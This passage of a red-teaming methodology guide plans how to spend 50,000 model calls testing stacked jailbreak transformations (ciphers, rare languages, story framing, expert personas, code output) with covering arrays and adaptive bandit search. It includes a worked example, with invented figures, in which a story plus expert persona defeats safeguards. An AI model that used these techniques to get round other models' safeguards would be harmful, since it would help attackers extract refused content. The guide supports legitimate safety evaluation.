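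Even this minimum doesn't guarantee coverage of every stack. About 832 of the 8,320 attempts would be exploratory, or roughly two per stack, and they would miss about 63 of the 432 stacks. If the tester used those 832 attempts on the 16-test array instead, each stack in the array would run on 52 requests and every pair would appear. But stacks outside the array would have no guaranteed chance of selection, so the tester would need a separate random sample to estimate the average.

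## A worked sampling plan for 50,000 model calls

With 50,000 calls to a target, a tester can measure single transformations, run a covering array and still search adaptively. The plan below illustrates this for the five-slot library of twelve transformations. The split of calls between stages is a judgement, and the success rates in the worked example of a failure are invented.

The tester tries each of 100 requests ten times per stack, so each stack takes 1,000 calls. Testing all 432 stacks would take 432,000 calls.

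| Stage | Calls | What runs | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baselines | 13,000 | The plain request and each transformation alone | What to expect from stacks without interaction |
| 2. Pairwise array | 20,000 | 20 stacks of three transformations | Which stacks do better or worse than expected |
| 3. Follow-up | 7,000 | Small factorials around two suspicious stacks | Which transformations are responsible |
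| 4. Search | 10,000 | Untested stacks, including the remaining triples | Whether worse stacks are easy to find |

These figures include only calls to the target. Judging takes at least another 50,000 calls. If the tester writes five versions of each prompt and sends each version twice, the model-written transformations in the first two stages take about 27,000 more calls. The plain request and the mechanical encodings have only one version. The tester also keeps 100 further requests unused until the retests.

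### The first 33 stacks

The plan uses a thousand calls on plain requests because repeated attempts need a matching baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts but a different judge.

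The second stage could use the 16-test array, but this plan assumes 20 tests so that no stack exceeds three transformations. These 20 cover all 115 pairs of levels, with every slot not listed set to "none":

| Test | Transformations | Test | Transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | story, expert, code | 11 | common language, altered characters, expert |
| 2 | document, character, table | 12 | rare language, computer encoding, expert |
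| 3 | common language, story, character | 13 | common language, cipher, code |
| 4 | rare language, document, code | 14 | mixed languages, computer encoding, code |
| 5 | mixed languages, expert, table | 15 | common language, cipher, table |
| 6 | cipher, document, expert | 16 | rare language, altered characters, table |
| 7 | computer encoding, story, table | 17 | rare language, cipher, story |
| 8 | altered characters, character, code | 18 | mixed languages, altered characters, story |
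| 9 | common language, computer encoding, document | 19 | rare language, computer encoding, character |
| 10 | mixed languages, altered characters, document | 20 | mixed languages, cipher, character |

The order is always language, encoding, framing, persona, output format. Together with the baselines, the array also covers 216 of the 387 three-way combinations of levels, or 56%.

The tester should check persistence before sending anything, because the check requires only the prompts. If altered characters destroy any framing, as in the earlier example, tests 10 and 18 lose their framing. Only these two tests contain four of the pairs (altered characters with either framing, and mixed languages with either framing), so the array would no longer cover them. At this point the tester can still change the array without using any calls to the target.

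After the array runs, the tester compares each stack's success rate with the additive prediction from stage 1. If most single transformations rarely work, a stack that beats its prediction by 10 percentage points deserves a follow-up, because chance would seldom produce a gap that large among 20 tests. If a stack does much worse than its best single transformation, the tester should check its prompts before calling the result antagonism.

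### Spending the search budget

The last stage has three parts. First, the tester draws 1,000 random pairs of stack and request from the whole library and tries each pair once to estimate the average success rate.

The next step is a sweep of the remaining triples. The library has 134 stacks of exactly three transformations, and the array contains 20 of them. Trying the other 114 once on each of 20 requests takes 2,280 calls. A stack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing all 20 attempts, so the sweep will miss some weak stacks but hardly any strong ones.

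The other 6,720 calls go to adaptive search, such as Thompson sampling, starting from the rates measured so far. The study by Zymet and colleagues gives a rough idea of what a search of this size might find. In 10,000 trials against Llama 3 70B, random combinations of requests and tactics succeeded 876 times, a cautious bandit 1,552 times and an aggressive one 4,500 times. Their system never reuses a combination that has already succeeded, which is worth copying because it prevents repeated successes from being counted as new ones. The target calls may not be the main expense, since one such simulation took 70 to 120 hours of GPU time, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*.

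### When to move money between stages

The tester should treat the split as a starting point and change it in these cases:

- **One transformation nearly always works alone.** Stacks that contain it have almost no room to do better. The tester can report it, rebuild the array without it and give any calls saved to the search.
- **No stack in the array looks suspicious.** The 7,000 follow-up calls can extend the sweep of triples from 20 requests per stack to about 80.
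- **More than two stacks look suspicious.** Each extra follow-up costs 3,500 calls, which come out of the adaptive search.
- **The developer changes the defence during the test.** Earlier rates may then be a poor guide, as the historical ranking was behind LlamaGuard in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*. Rerunning the 13 baselines once on 20 requests takes only 260 calls and shows whether the ranking has changed.

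### Three-way coverage on the same budget

A tester who expects failures to need three transformations could build a three-way array instead of a pairwise one. At 1,000 calls per stack, the theoretical minimum of 48 tests would leave 2,000 calls for everything else. The 64-test array described earlier would need 64,000 calls, which exceeds the budget.

The plan needs fewer model calls if each stack runs on only some of the requests. The 64-test orthogonal array has room for a sixth slot with four levels, which the tester can use to assign requests. The tester divides the 100 requests into four groups of 25 with a similar mix of topics and difficulty, and each stack runs on the group that matches its level in the sixth slot. Because the array covers every three-way combination of levels, every pair of levels from the other five slots appears with all four groups, so each pair still runs on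 all 100 requests.

| Method | Stacks | Calls per stack | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible three-way array | 48 | 1,000 | 48,000 |
| 64-test array, all requests | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| 64-test array, a quarter of the requests each | 64 | 250 | 16,000 |
| Sweep of the remaining triples | 114 | 20 | 2,280 |

The third option uses fewer model calls than the pairwise array in the plan, but testing each stack on a quarter of the requests doubles its standard error. A particular triple may also be tested on only 25 requests. If it works on just five of the 100, there is a 23% chance that none of those five are among the 25. Some of the 64 stacks also contain four or five transformations, which may be too many for the request to remain readable.

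The 64-test array with divided requests is probably the better choice for a tester who mainly wants a list of failures. The plan keeps the pairwise array because its stacks are short and well measured, which means the follow-up needs few calls.

### Following one failure

Suppose test 1, which combines a story, an expert persona and an answer in code, succeeds in 46% of attempts. Alone, the story succeeds in 10%, the expert persona in 4% and the code format in 3%, while the plain request succeeds in 1%. The additive prediction for all three is 10 + 4 + 3 − 2 × 1 = 15%, so the combination's success rate is 31 percentage points higher than predicted.

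Ruling out combinations that also appear in passing tests helps little here, because 54 of the 57 pairs of transformations appear in only one test of the array. Elimination can also point to too large a combination. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, two conditions produce a wrong answer unless two others send the program down a different branch first, and elimination blames two combinations of three conditions. The tester therefore works with success rates:

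1. **Confirm the failure (300 calls).** Write three new versions of each prompt and send each once. Suppose 45% succeed, so the first result wasn't a fluke of particular wordings.
2. **Check persistence (no target calls).** Suppose all three effects are present in 410 of the 500 original prompts, and the story and expert in 480. If the prompts that lost the code format succeed about as often as the rest, the format probably isn't needed.
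3. **Remove one part at a time (1,200 calls).** Run each of the three pairs four times on the 100 requests. The other five cells of the factorial already exist.
4. **Estimate the interaction (no new calls).** Compare the pair with the predictions from its parts.
5. **Retest on the 100 unused requests (2,000 calls).** Run the plain request, each part and the pair five times per request.

The third step completes this table:

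| Parts present | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Story | 10% |
| Expert | 4% |
| Code | 3% |
| Story, expert | 44% |
| Story, code | 13% |
| Expert, code | 6% |
| All three | 46% |

Removing the code format barely reduces the effect, while removing either the story or the expert eliminates most of it. The tester could stop after testing the story with the expert, since stage 1 already measured each alone. Testing the other two pairs takes 800 calls and shows that neither pair is a second cause, which the tester might have missed by removing parts in sequence.

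For the story and expert combined, the measured 44% exceeds the 13% predicted under both additivity and independent action and the 31% predicted under log-odds, so there is synergy on all three scales. The three-way interaction is −1 point, too small to distinguish from zero.

These estimates are probably somewhat high, because the tester picked this stack for its high rate. Suppose the rates on the new requests are 1%, 9%, 4% and 38%. The interaction is then 38 − 9 − 4 + 1 = 26 percentage points. If the interaction score for individual requests has a standard deviation of 0.38, the 95% interval runs from about 19 to 33 points.

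All four cells of the retest should run together in random order, since rates can drift between sessions. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues reran one condition twice after correcting their encoding, and the number of requests broken fell from 67 to 61 in one rerun and 59 in the other. They therefore compare results only within the same round of testing.

The tester can then save the failing prompts and run them on every later version of the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends turning successful attacks into regression tests. The tester should also check any fix against new prompts built from the same pair, because a developer could block the saved prompts without removing the weakness.

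### What to report

The example entries below continue the assumption that altered characters destroy any framing:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Levels | All 17, with the languages, encodings and personas each one includes |
| Constraints | At most three transformations in the array; one level per slot |
| Order | Language, encoding, framing, persona, format; no other order tested |
| 2-way coverage | 115 of 115 pairs in the array; 111 persist, or 113 after the sweep |
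| 3-way coverage | 216 of 387 after the array, of which 206 persist; 387 after the sweep, of which 367 persist |
| Repeats | 10 per request in stages 1 and 2; versions and draws listed separately |
| Judge error | Missed and false successes, for each target and class of transformation |
| Success per attempt | 46% for test 1, with an interval based on requests |
| Success within 10 attempts | 78% of requests for test 1 |
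| Search budget | 1,000 random attempts, 2,280 in the sweep, 6,720 adaptive; selection rule stated |
| Untested combinations | 279 stacks outside the planned tests: 51 of two transformations and 228 of four or five |

The table gives two figures for three-way coverage because a single percentage would hide how little testing some combinations received. The sweep raises coverage to 100%, but some triples appear in only 20 attempts.

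Measuring the judge's error rate requires a separate sample from these prompts. Bugnot and colleagues found that their safety judge agreed with human labels on 94.35% of responses in a public dataset, but that doesn't establish its accuracy on answers to stacked prompts. False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts. At the 2.3% rate used earlier, and assuming independent errors, 21% of requests would have at least one false success within ten attempts, even if the target were perfectly safe.

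Reporting how many attempts the first success takes also helps. If k of M stored draws succeed, the expected position of the first success in a random order is (M + 1) ÷ (k + 1). A request with two successes in ten draws would take 3.7 attempts on average.

Another useful measure is Wan and Wang's residual failure, the share of requests that pass a test set but fail elsewhere in the library. With this plan, a tester can count the requests that pass the first 33 stacks but fail in the random sample or the search. That count is a minimum, since most combinations of those requests with other stacks remain untested.

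For high-risk systems, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting the attacker's capabilities and tool access, and the criteria for success. The survey also advises combining automated tests for breadth with human attackers for depth, but this plan has no budget for human attackers.

### Published protocols that combine both approaches

The closest published match is *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research. *CART* describes a system in which one model writes tests, the target responds and a third model judges the result. The system first tries each of 12 risk categories, such as prompt injection or hallucination, then uses Thompson sampling to decide which to revisit. Every fourth test normally starts from a case in an existing collection, and a separate rule makes the test-writing model vary features such as language, persona and format.

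Such a search narrowed quickly in one run of 99 rounds. The initial sweep of 12 rounds found no failures. The first failure appeared in round 13, and 58 of the 87 rounds after the sweep went to two categories. A single test per category is also weak evidence for deciding where to look, because a category that fails 20% of the time will pass that test 80% of the time. The sweep covers kinds of failure, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular pair of transformations ever appears.

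On every target with an available baseline, CART found more failures than replaying the stored prompts did. But CART also rewrote the prompts, so the gain could come from better writing instead of adaptive selection. Running the same writer with randomly chosen categories would separate the two effects. The researchers say the rates describe what their search found, not how often failures occur in use.

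Their results also give a reason to recheck the judge during an adaptive search. When seven judges scored the same replayed prompts and responses, the failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5%. In adaptive runs with GPT-5.5 writing the tests, they ranged from 27.7% to 77.0% depending on the judge. Each combination ran only once, so some of that range may be due to chance. But the judge's errors can change the search as well as the score, because its verdicts influence which tests come next.

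Other protocols divide the work differently:

| Protocol | Planned part | Adaptive part | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50,000-call plan | 13 baselines, 20 stacks and a sweep of triples | Search over stacks | Every pair; every triple on a few requests |
| CART | One test per risk category | Thompson sampling over categories | Each category once |
| *ContextualJailbreak* | Ranking of 9 transformations | Evolutionary search with the best 5 | Each transformation |
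| *Budgeted Attack Scheduling* | 30 attacks measured on 50 requests | Thompson sampling on 100 other requests | Each attack in the first part |
| Timm and colleagues | Random and expert-chosen variants | None | None |

*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) supports screening transformations before a search. It ranked nine transformations and added them to the search in that order. The success rate fell to 80% with eight, and the paper suggests that the weaker ones added noise or made the search less efficient, so it kept five. Screening saves money, but a low-ranked transformation could still be essential in one particular pair, and a search without it will never find that pair. The paper also made its selection on a single model, gpt-oss-20b.

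Timm and colleagues exclude methods that revise an attack after seeing the target's response, but they allow rewrites by a language model that never sees the response. Their results are easier to compare between targets because every target faces the same initial set of attacks. The first two stages of the 50,000-call plan have the same advantage, but the follow-up and search will differ between targets. A tester comparing two models should therefore compare results from the first 33 stacks and the random sample, and list the search results separately.
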